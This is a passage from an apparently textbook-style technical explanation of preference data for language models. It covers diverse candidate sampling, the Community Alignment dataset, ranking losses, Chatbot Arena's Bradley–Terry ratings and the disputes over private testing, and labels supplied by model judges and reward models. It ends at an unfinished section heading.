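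| Value to learn | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, negatively correlated samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

A win rate of 50% means training did not move the model towards the value. Drawing candidates from 21 models helped little, because the models tended to give the same kinds of answer. When candidates expressed a value equally, the researchers picked the winner arbitrarily, so a model could learn nothing about the value from those labels. Across two model sizes, four training methods and four values, negatively correlated samples gave the highest win rate in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by putting examples in its prompt.

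The same judge supplied the labels and measured the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn that judge's preferences, even where the judge is wrong about a value. It doesn't test whether people would like the trained models or whether the models' answers remained as useful. The researchers also chose the two value dimensions, after a smaller study in which about 200 people per country could write their own preferred responses. Two dimensions are enough to show that ordinary candidates leave out something people want, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they are weaker evidence that negatively correlated sampling brings out other kinds of preference.

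### The dataset

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. About 66% are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi, and the rest in English. In each comparison, a person chose one of four responses. In the first set of a conversation, three responses were negatively correlated and the fourth was a default one. In later sets, all four were negatively correlated. People were told to follow their own opinion, whereas OpenAI's summary labellers had to apply the researchers' standard. For 44% of comparisons, people also explained their choice in writing.

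For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people chose from the same set of responses. The paper calls this a first for a preference dataset, although MultiPref already had four labels for every pair. Ten choices give only a rough estimate of how opinion divides. The typical person completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, so researchers can also look for tastes that persist across prompts.

The dataset still covers some people and subjects poorly. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions, and 77% of the US participants had at least a post-secondary degree. The researchers selected subsets, totalling 2,215 people, to roughly match each country's generative AI users on age and gender, and national figures on ethnicity, but they did not balance these subsets on education. They also excluded politics and health, where values may divide people most, when generating the shared prompts.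 Participants could raise these subjects in their own prompts, but usually only one person judged the responses to each of those prompts.

### From one choice to several pairs

A triple holds only two responses, so a choice among four must be split into several triples. If someone picks A from A, B, C and D, that gives three pairs: A over B, A over C and A over D. The choice doesn't show whether B is better than C. Bhattacharjee and colleagues converted 10,964 Community Alignment choices into 32,891 pairs this way for their study of flattery.

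The three pairs come from one decision, so their labels are not independent. If a labeller misreads A, all three labels may be wrong. Even without mistakes, a labeller choosing among four equally good responses picks A a quarter of the time, and A then wins all three pairs. Three independent coin flips would all favour A only an eighth of the time.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a 1.5-point difference in agreeableness between chosen and rejected responses. The standard error of this difference would be 0.3 points if all 32,891 pairs were independent, and 0.5 points if the three pairs from each choice always showed a difference in the same direction.

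Near-identical candidates can also change which response appears more popular, because they split the choices of people who want that kind of response. Suppose 60% of people want a secular reply to the message about loss and 40% want a religious one, and the four candidates are three almost identical secular replies and one religious reply. Out of 100 people, 40 pick the religious reply and about 20 pick each secular one. The religious reply is then preferred to each secular reply in about 40 of 60 recorded pairs, or 67%, although only 40% of people would choose it in a direct comparison. Negatively correlated sampling makes such near-duplicates less common.

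A full ranking avoids this problem because it shows which response each person prefers in every pair. In the example, 60% of people would rank all three secular replies above the religious one. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine.

OpenAI used such rankings to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 training prompts. The researchers dropped ties, although their instructions encouraged contractors to declare a tie when two responses seemed similar in quality.

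At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it learned details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. Each response to a prompt with nine responses appears in eight pairs, so one pass could adjust the model to the same text eight times. Ouyang and colleagues instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses:

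loss for one prompt = − [2 / (K(K − 1))] · sum over its pairs of log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out labels. It also saved computation because the reward model scored each response only once. Averaging also keeps prompts with more responses from dominating, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as one with four.

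Averaging changes the weight of each prompt, but the formula still treats the pairs as separate decisions. Four equally good responses have 24 possible rankings, each with probability 1/24. Six independent coin flips have 64 possible outcomes, and 40 of them contradict every ranking, for instance by putting A over B, B over C and C over A. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, assigns probability only to possible orders. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses ranked A, B, C, with strengths a, b and c, the probability is

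p(A, B, C) = a / (a + b + c) · b / (b + c)

Zhu and colleagues prove that if this model is correct, scores fitted to either the pairs or the whole rankings approach the true scores as the dataset grows. With a large dataset, fitting whole rankings gives more precise scores from the same labels.

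## Chatbot Arena: turning public votes into win rates and a ranking

Developers use most preference datasets to train models, but Chatbot Arena, a public website, uses preference labels mainly to rank models. Anyone can type a prompt and read replies from two unnamed language models side by side. Visitors can continue the conversation before they vote for the better reply, declare a tie or press "both are bad". The site hides the models' names until visitors have voted, so they can't simply reward a company they like. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible don't affect the ranking.

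Chatbot Arena began collecting votes in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes, and that 77% of the conversations were in English. The project later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*. Its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes on 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026). The company sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) puts its annualised revenue from this service at $100 million.

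Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. The leaderboard includes only models that the public can use and that have at least 1,000 votes. Developers can also test unreleased models under code names. Every battle (the site's term for a comparison) includes at least one public model.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that exclude some votes from the ranking: those on surplus copies of very common prompts (about 10% of votes), those from conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4%), and those from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Since May 2026, the ranking has also included votes from people who came to chat with one model. Arena turns 10% of those sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models. These users' prompts tend to be longer and harder and more often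 concern programming.

### One score per model

A reward model scores each response to each prompt. Arena instead gives each model a single score, using only the names of the two models in each vote, A and B, and a result h, which is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Chiang and colleagues allow h to take any value from 0 to 1, so a tie can count as one half. If "both are bad" also counts as one half, h is the same for a tie between two excellent replies as for two useless ones.

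The average of h over all battles between A and B is A's win rate against B. Putting these averages in a table with one row and one column per model gives the win matrix. The Bradley–Terry model then summarises the whole table with one score s for each model:

p(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B)

Arena reports the scores on the Elo scale, where one point of score equals about 174 rating points. Suppose three models have each met the other two a hundred times:

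| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties | First model's win rate, ties as half | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 57.8% |
| A and C | 64 | 20 | 16 | 72% | 74.2% |
| B and C | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70% | 67.8% |

With the best-fitting scores, each model's expected wins add up to its actual wins. A had 60 + 72 = 132 wins, and the fit gives it 57.8 + 74.2 = 132. If C's score is 0, B's is 0.744 and A's is 1.057. With C's rating set at 1,400, B's is 1,529 and A's is 1,584.

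The fitted win rates are each off by about two percentage points because the model has only two score differences with which to match three observed win rates. From the A–B and B–C results alone, the Bradley–Terry model would predict that A beats C 78% of the time, but the observed rate is 72%. A mismatch of that size could easily be chance with a hundred votes per pair, but with a hundred thousand it would show that one score per model can't exactly describe how these models compare.

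Chatbot Arena originally used Elo ratings, which change after every vote. An Elo system has a setting for how far one result moves the ratings, and the ranking can depend on such choices, according to University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025). The order of the votes also affects the ratings. Fitting all the votes at once avoids both problems. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) adds that the scores from such a fit converge to the true ones, if true ones exist, while scores updated vote by vote do not.

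### Which models meet

Some pairs of models need more votes than others, so Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. An interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so a pair with 100 votes would be chosen about 31 times as often as an equally variable pair with 1,000.

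Uneven sampling affects the precision of the scores and, when the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right, the scores themselves. In the example, A leads B by 55 points. If A and B had met a thousand times instead of a hundred, with the same win rates in all three pairs, the fitted scores would match A's 60% win rate against B more closely, and A's lead would grow to 68 points.

Chiang and colleagues correct for this by dividing each vote's contribution to the loss by the probability of choosing its pair:

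loss = − sum over votes of [h · log p + (1 − h) · log(1 − p)] / P(pair)

In the example, this restores the 55-point lead. When Arena adopted an improved version in July 2025, its confidence intervals widened because the few votes on a rare pair now carry more weight.

Arena's current rules state that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however the site chooses its pairs. Reweighting corrects for how often two models were paired, but it can't supply votes for models that were never paired, perhaps because one was retired before the other appeared. It also doesn't correct for changes in the voters or their prompts between one model's retirement and the other's arrival.

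### Intervals, ranks and win rates

Arena gives each rating a 95% confidence interval. It used to calculate these intervals by repeatedly drawing thousands of votes at random from the data and refitting the scores, but it now uses a formula that gives nearly the same result. Chiang and colleagues chose "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In that case, the standard errors measure the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, but not how well those scores describe the language models.

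In the three-model example, A's 55-point lead over B has an interval of roughly ±58 points, so B could be better. With 10,000 votes per pair, the interval would be about ±6. Arena's published intervals also narrow as votes increase. In a table of ratings from October 2026, Arena gives ±7 points for a model with about 10,000 votes and ±2 for one with 125,000. On its leaderboard for one category of prompts, a model with only 605 votes has ±25.

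Alongside each rank, Arena reports a rank spread, which is the range of ranks that the intervals allow:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's interval

worst rank = 1 + number of models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit

The top model in the October table was rated 1,526 ± 7 and the second 1,516 ± 7. Their intervals overlap, so the top model's rank spread is 1 to 2. Overlap is a cautious test, because if the errors in the two ratings were independent, the 10-point gap would be about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence that the first model was better.

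The Elo formula converts a rating gap into an expected win rate, with ties counted as half. On the November leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520. A gap of 7 points gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) = 51.0%

The leader's expected win rate is only 55% against the fifteenth-ranked model, which has 1,493 points, and 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305. A visitor comparing two of the top fifteen models on a few prompts would have little chance of telling which is rated higher.

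### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may choose a reply partly because it is long or neatly laid out. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research organisation then running the site, introduced an adjustment for four features: a reply's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. It works like the length adjustment for the Reddit summaries:

p(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + b₁ · length difference + b₂ · difference in headings + b₃ · difference in bold passages + b₄ · difference in list items)

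The votes determine both the scores and the coefficients b₁ to b₄. This is possible only because a model's style varies from one reply to the next. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time when A's reply is the longer one, but only 50% of the time when it is the shorter. If longer counts as +1 and shorter as −1, the log-odds give two equations:

(s_A − s_B) + b = 0.85

(s_A − s_B) − b = 0

The solution is a score lead of 0.42 and a length effect b of 0.42, so A would win 60% of the time with replies of equal length. If A's replies were always longer, we would have only the first equation, and a lead of 0.85 with no length effect would fit the votes as well as no lead with a length effect of 0.85. Adding other models wouldn't separate the two effects if each model's replies also had a fixed length, because the effect of that length could be included in the model's score.

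Arena can estimate the style coefficients because replies vary in style, but the estimates don't prove that style caused the votes. If a model writes longer replies on subjects where it is more accurate, part of the length coefficient will reflect accuracy, and the adjustment will remove some of the model's credit for being accurate. The effects of style can also differ between tasks. In August 2025, Arena left the adjustment out of its leaderboard for web-search models because style seemed to affect those votes differently.

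Arena uses the same method to correct for two biases it found in battles that start from ordinary chats. Voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Each bias now has its own term in the fit. The position term is easy to separate from the model scores because each model appears on both sides.

The gap between two models' style-adjusted ratings predicts how often one would win if their replies matched in style. Their actual replies may differ in style, so a developer who wants to know which model people would choose, style included, needs the unadjusted ratings.

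### What a 51% win rate means

Like any win rate, the leader's 51% over the second model could mean that it has about a 51% chance of winning on every prompt, or that it is certain to win on 51% of prompts and lose on the rest. In the first case, the choice of model hardly matters. In the second, someone who could tell which prompts suit which model would do much better by using both. We can't tell from the text votes which case is true, because only the person who wrote the prompt judges each pair of replies.

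The overall ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. Arena publishes separate rankings by subject and difficulty. Its "expert" category contains only 5.5% of prompts, so a model could be much better on these and gain little in the overall ranking. The votes from ordinary chats that Arena added in 2026 give programming and long prompts more weight than before.

The voters are people who choose to visit a free website, not a random sample of any population. Chiang and colleagues found that their votes agreed well with those of expert raters, but this doesn't show that doctors or schoolchildren would rank the models in the same order. Voters' standards can also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) uses Arena to study rising standards, since many models stayed the same while the public judged them for months. If voters became equally strict with every model, the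 ratings would stay the same, although more people might press "both are bad".

A model's average win rate also depends on its opponents. In the three-model example, A's average is 66%. Adding three exact copies of C to the site would raise A's average to about 70%, because A would then have one win rate of 60% and four of 72%. Bradley–Terry scores account for opponents' strength, so adding weak models inflates a model's rating much less than its average win rate.

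### Why an evaluation should be a win rate

Zhang and Ranganath asked which ways of evaluating a model follow from preference data alone, and they set two conditions. The first, preference-consistency, covers the simplest case, with one prompt x, a model that always gives response y, and an anchor that always gives y0. The evaluation must then be h(p(y ≻ y0 | x)) for some strictly increasing function h, so a response that people are more likely to prefer to y0 must get a higher value.

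The second condition, prevalence-consistency, requires an evaluation to weight replies, prompts and anchor responses in proportion to how often they occur. For example, if a model behaves like model 1 in 80% of its replies and like model 2 in the other 20%, its evaluation must be 0.8 times that of model 1 plus 0.2 times that of model 2.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation meets both conditions if and only if it has the form

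evaluation = average of h(p(y ≻ y0 | x)), with x drawn from the prompts, y from the model and y0 from the anchor

The formula follows from splitting up the mixtures. The second condition lets us split the evaluation by prompt, then by the model's response, then by the anchor's response, until each part contains one prompt and one response from each side. The first condition gives the value of each part, and adding these values, weighted by how often each part occurs, gives the average.

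If h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h can rank models differently. Suppose model M beats the anchor 95% of the time on one prompt and 35% on another, while model N beats it 70% of the time on both:

| Model | Win rate on prompt 1 | Win rate on prompt 2 | Ordinary win rate | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 95% | 35% | 65% | 1.16 |
| N | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.85 |

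N has the higher win rate, but M has the higher average log-odds, which under the Bradley–Terry model is its average score lead over the anchor. Neither condition favours one measure over the other. Zhang and Ranganath also show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds for individual responses, the best possible model is the same for every h and every anchor. The choice of h and anchor therefore matters only when comparing imperfect models like M and N.

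The theorem doesn't determine which prompts, anchor or labellers to use, or whether the labellers' preferences are worth following. Its second condition also rules out some reasonable aims. Dangerous advice in one of every thousand replies can lower a model's ordinary win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, however serious the harm. A model that always tells the same joke gets the same win rate as one that tells a hundred equally popular jokes. Someone who cares about rare but serious harms or variety needs another measure as well.

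If every pair of models carries equal weight and there is no style adjustment, Arena's Bradley–Terry scores rank the models in the same order as their average win rates against all the others. This is because each model's fitted total of wins equals its actual total, and a higher score always means a higher fitted total against the same field. In effect, the other models on the site serve as the anchor. The two orders can differ if there is a style adjustment or if some pairs never met.

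### Private tests

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard. The paper found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers could choose to publish only the version they liked best.

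Choosing the highest of several ratings favours versions that were lucky with their votes. If all N versions are equally good, the expected excess depends on N and on the number of votes for each. The table assumes evenly matched opponents and no ties:

| Versions tested | Expected excess with 1,000 votes each | Expected excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
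| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, although their paper gives about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread. LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Ties make the votes less variable, which lowers the figure. But Arena's current minimum is only 1,000 votes, and 11 points gained by luck would be more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026.

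To gain 50 points by picking the best of 20 versions, a developer would need versions whose ratings had a standard deviation of about 27 points. With thousands of votes, chance alone produces far less variation, so most of the gain would come from real differences between the versions. The operators argue in *Feedback on Figure 7* that gains from real differences are not a problem, because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is a fair defense of the released model's rating, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a company with 27 attempts has an advantage over one with a single attempt, or that the winning version may suit Arena's voters better than the company's own users.

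Singh and colleagues also ran a test on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The operators replied that the confidence intervals, about ±21 points each, overlap. With intervals that wide, two identical copies would differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. A developer could still have published only the higher rating, though. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,097 and 1,059, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors.

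The operators denied favouring large companies. They said any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, that their policy had been public since March 2024, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories, and suspected that only some developers knew private testing was available.

Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every private result and limiting each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. Arena's current rules still let developers test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version. Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's rating as "preliminary" until the model receives enough new votes after release. These votes weren't used to choose which version to release, so they shrink the excess in the rating that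 came from lucky early votes. If the old votes still count toward the rating, an equal number of new ones would halve that excess.

### Unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues found that the site showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the smaller company Reka peaked at 3.3%. An earlier LMArena policy gave the ten highest-rated models a sampling weight of 3 to improve visitors' experience. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still mentioned extra sampling for new and leading models.

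One dispute about exposure is over what counts as an open model. The operators objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' paper reports that 8.9% of the data went to fully open-source models and another 29.7% to open-weight models, which anyone can download but whose developers keep other parts, such as the training data, private. The two shares total 38.6%, close to the operators' figure.

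Reweighting can correct the ratings for unequal exposure, but developers whose models appear in more battles still receive more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the data. In their experiments, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

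The operators pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a model judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's ranking of models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overestimate one trained on very similar prompts. The experiment shows that Arena data help with Arena-style prompts according to a model judge, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, the trained model would gain in human votes.

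Singh and colleagues also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. This can make the ranking less reliable, because comparisons between old and new models depend on chains of battles from different periods with different prompts. The operators promised to mark retired models clearly, and the current rules refer to a public list.

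### Ranks that depend on a few votes

Individual ranks are fragile when ratings are close. For a model with 10,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, deleting 29 of its wins would lower its rating by about one point. The models in sixth to tenth place on the November leaderboard were only three points apart, so deleting a few dozen well-chosen votes out of more than nine million could change their order. Lowering the 10,000-vote model's rating by seven points, enough to close the gap at the top of the leaderboard, would require deleting about 200 wins, or 2% of its votes.

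Deleting the same number of votes at random would usually have almost no effect, because it would remove wins and losses alike. The ranking is more vulnerable to votes that lean one way, such as those from a group of people voting for one company, and to filters that affect one model more than others. Arena's check for anomalous voters should catch some of the one-sided votes. Its rank spreads also show that neighbouring models may be tied, although the leaderboard still gives every model a separate rank.

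## UltraFeedback and later datasets: labels supplied by models

Models now supply or confirm the labels in many training datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40 million pairs for training reward models. People helped to check only about a million of the pairs, and models supplied or confirmed nearly all the other labels. By comparison, Arena took more than three years to collect nine million votes from the public. A language model can compare two responses directly or rate each one, and a trained reward model can score them. Sometimes the label is based on which model wrote each response, without anyone or any model judging them.

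### A judge compares two responses

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic replaced crowdworkers with a language model for part of its data. People still supplied the 135,296 helpfulness labels, but a model supplied all 182,831 harmlessness labels. An assistant model wrote two responses to a prompt meant to provoke bad behaviour. A separate model judge then received the conversation, the responses marked (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random for each pair. One principle asks which response "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The text ended with "The answer is:", and the researchers read off the probabilities that the judge gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as the next words. Scaling the two so that they add up to 1 gives a soft label:

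soft label for A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = σ(log P(A) − log P(B))

If the log probabilities are −1.2 for A and −2.0 for B, the probabilities are 0.301 and 0.135, and the soft label for A is 0.301 / 0.436, or 0.69. A reward model trained on this label has the lowest loss when it scores A 0.8 higher than B, which is the difference between the two log probabilities.

Rounding the label to 1 removes that limit. Raising A's lead from 0.8 to 3 increases the loss on the soft label from 0.62 to 0.98 but lowers the loss on the rounded label from 0.37 to 0.05. Rounding also makes a 0.69 indistinguishable from a 0.99, much as a majority vote hides the size of the majority. Across many similar pairs, single human labels still show how opinion is divided, but rounded labels would all favor the same side.

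Soft labels worked much better than rounded ones in *Constitutional AI*, although this was a qualitative judgement. The judge's probabilities were also reasonably well calibrated on a set of test questions. But when the judge reasoned in writing before answering, it usually stated which option was better, and its probabilities were then close to 0 or 1. The researchers got better results by limiting them to between 40% and 60%. This caps the best-fitting score lead at 0.41, but it can't restore the lost differences between labels, since nearly every label becomes 0.4 or 0.6. Averaging over several pieces of reasoning for each pair could restore some of them, but would take more compute.

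In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score both responses in each pair of a Chinese dataset, then score them again in the opposite order to cancel out position bias. Suppose A deserves 4.0 and B deserves 4.2, but GPT-4 adds 0.5 to whichever response comes first. A wins 4.5 to 4.2 when it comes first and loses 4.0 to 4.7 when it comes second. Averaging each response's two scores gives A 4.25 and B 4.45, so B wins by the correct margin of 0.2.

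The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of responses. Jin and colleagues had 65 models answer each prompt, which gives 2,080 pairs, or 4,160 comparisons if each pair is judged in both orders. To reduce this number, they grouped the responses by similarity and kept five, which leaves ten pairs.

### A judge rates each response

Rating each response individually avoids the large number of comparisons that pairwise labels require. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built the *UltraFeedback* dataset by gathering 63,967 prompts and having four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written standard for each score and giving its reasons. To keep its standards consistent, the researchers showed it all four responses to a prompt at once.

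In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 compared several responses in one prompt and rated them on four aspects. Reward models trained partly on these ratings predicted human labels in four other datasets 71.0% of the time. Accuracy was 69.9% when Cui and colleagues instead used an overall score that GPT-4 gave each response in a separate prompt. The small gain could come from the shared prompt or from the division into four aspects.

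Here is how ratings become a pair, with invented ratings for "What do I do when I have a hole in my trousers?":

| Response | Instructions | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: steps for sewing on a patch | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: advice to see a tailor or buy an iron-on patch | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 |
| C: "Fix the hole." | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3.75 |
| D: "Take them off." | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.75 |

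If the rule is to pair the best response with the worst, A becomes the chosen response and D the rejected one. The stored triple contains only the prompt and these two texts, without B, C or any of the ratings.

Small models often give different responses the same rating. In *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B rated responses to about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and gave about 80% of the responses a 4 out of 5. Two of these responses drawn at random would tie at least 64% of the time. Even in UltraFeedback itself, the four responses to each prompt make 383,802 possible pairs, but Cui and colleagues count only 340,025. The other 11% presumably have equal ratings.

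Jin and colleagues chose comparisons over ratings because similar responses often received identical ratings in their early tests. But in *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ratings produced a better model. They used the same prompts and the same number of pairs for each method, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct supply the labels, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 43.5 with simple ratings of one response at a time, to 41.5 with simple comparisons, and to 40.3 with comparisons that used detailed guidelines and written explanations.

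The two findings are compatible, because identical ratings matter less if researchers can choose pairs whose ratings differ. Three of the five benchmarks also use model judges, so part of the advantage could come from a closer match to those judges' preferences.

### Which responses make the pair

The four trousers responses can produce quite different data, depending on the rule for picking pairs:

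| Rule | Pairs | Average gap in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | A over D | 2.00 |
| Best against a random other | A over B, C or D, each a third of the time | 1.08 |
| Every pair with a gap of at least 1 | A over C, A over D, B over D, C over D | 1.44 |
| Every pair | All six | 1.13 |

Pairing best with worst gives the most reliable labels. If the error in each average rating has a standard deviation of 0.5, the higher-rated response is almost certainly better when the gap is 2, but only about 64% of the time when the gap is 0.25. But this rule never pairs two good answers, so a model can't learn from these labels to prefer A to B. With best against random, A wins every time, so the labels don't show how B, C and D rank against each other. With a minimum gap, "Fix the hole." loses to A and beats D, which places it between them.

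He and colleagues tested gaps of different sizes on a scale from 0 to 9. A model trained on pairs with gaps of 2 or 3 had an average score 1.3 points higher than one trained on pairs with a gap of 1, and 5.4 points higher than one trained on pairs with gaps of 4 or more. They suggest that pairs with small gaps are too noisy and those with large gaps are too easy. The level of the ratings mattered even more. When they kept the mix of gaps the same, a model trained on pairs whose chosen response was rated at least 8 scored 9.4 points higher than one trained on pairs where it was rated 6 or less.

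Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, looked for pairs with a large difference in quality but little difference in anything else. They divided a measure of the gap in reward by the total difference between the texts:

pair quality = (σ(reward gap) − 0.5) / (edit distance + difference in log probability + 1)

The edit distance counts the word pieces that must change to turn one response into the other. The log probabilities come from the model before training. If two pairs have the same reward gap, the rule picks the pair whose responses are more alike. Choosing pairs this way generally gave better results than pairing the responses with the highest and lowest rewards.

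### A reward model scores the responses

A reward model can replace the judge by scoring the responses, and software then picks a pair based on the scores. Huang and Goyal sampled five responses to each prompt from one model and usually paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. A reward model processes each response only once, but its labels repeat what it learned from earlier labels, including their errors.

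A higher score on a test of reward models doesn't guarantee better training data. He et al. compared a leading reward model, which scored 94.3 on RewardBench, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 84.0. Models trained on Llama's ratings scored 1.4 points higher on average.

Liu and colleagues used reward models, language models and people to check public datasets from more than 40 sources over eight rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, then tested it on pairs labelled by people. For each test pair the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar unchecked pairs for labelling. When it was right with probability p, they retrieved 8 · (1 − p), rounded up, which gives four pairs at 60% and one pair at 90%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts.

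For the remaining tens of millions of pairs, the researchers used no further human labels. They kept an existing label if the best reward model gave it a probability above 50%, and otherwise had the language models label the pair. They then filtered the pairs with a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, which left about 26 million. Adding some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised a reward model's average score on seven tests from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were wrong.

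In an early version, training on another 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve the starting reward model. Filtering a smaller sample with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering with people raised it by 2.3. How much people helped depended on their tools. In a separate test, labellers who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between the samples. Giving them guidelines written by a language model for each pair increased the gain to 1.1 points. Labellers who could also search the web, run code and consult language models raised it by 3.2 points. These results favour careful checking over quick judgements, whether by people or models.

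### The label follows from the source

The cheapest method labels pairs without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) paired each response from a small model with one from an even smaller model in the same family, and always labeled the larger model's response as preferred. The paper compared these pairs with the data for Tülu 3, an open recipe in which GPT-4o rates responses from strong models. Before training on either dataset, the model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Tülu 3's data raised the average to 63.0, and pairs from Qwen 2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters raised it to 63.4.

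The chosen responses were mostly no better than the trained model's own. Preference training can still use them because it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, rather than teaching the model to copy the chosen one. Weaknesses that both responses share largely cancel out, so the model learns from their differences.

To test the labels separately, Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the same Qwen pairs. Its labels matched the size rule on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. Reversing about a fifth of the labels therefore made little difference. They also built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen models and used GPT-4o's ratings from 1 to 5 to measure the average quality gap in each. Larger gaps improved results up to about 0.55 but not beyond. Pairing the largest model with either of the next two largest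 made the trained model worse, perhaps because it learned to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open family of models, applied the method to reasoning. Imitating Qwen3 32B's written reasoning had started to make Olmo worse, so the developers paired Qwen3 32B's responses with much worse ones. Preference training on these pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model's score from 66.2 to 70.7 on the mathematics competition AIME 2025 and from 75.8 to 81.9 on a programming test, but its score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 83.9 to 80.6.

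Instructions can also create the quality gap between paired responses. Xu and colleagues asked one model for two responses, one worth 10 out of 10 and one worth only 3, and always labelled the first as preferred. In later rounds they replaced the 3 with a 5 and then a 9 to make the pairs harder.

### When the source gives the label away

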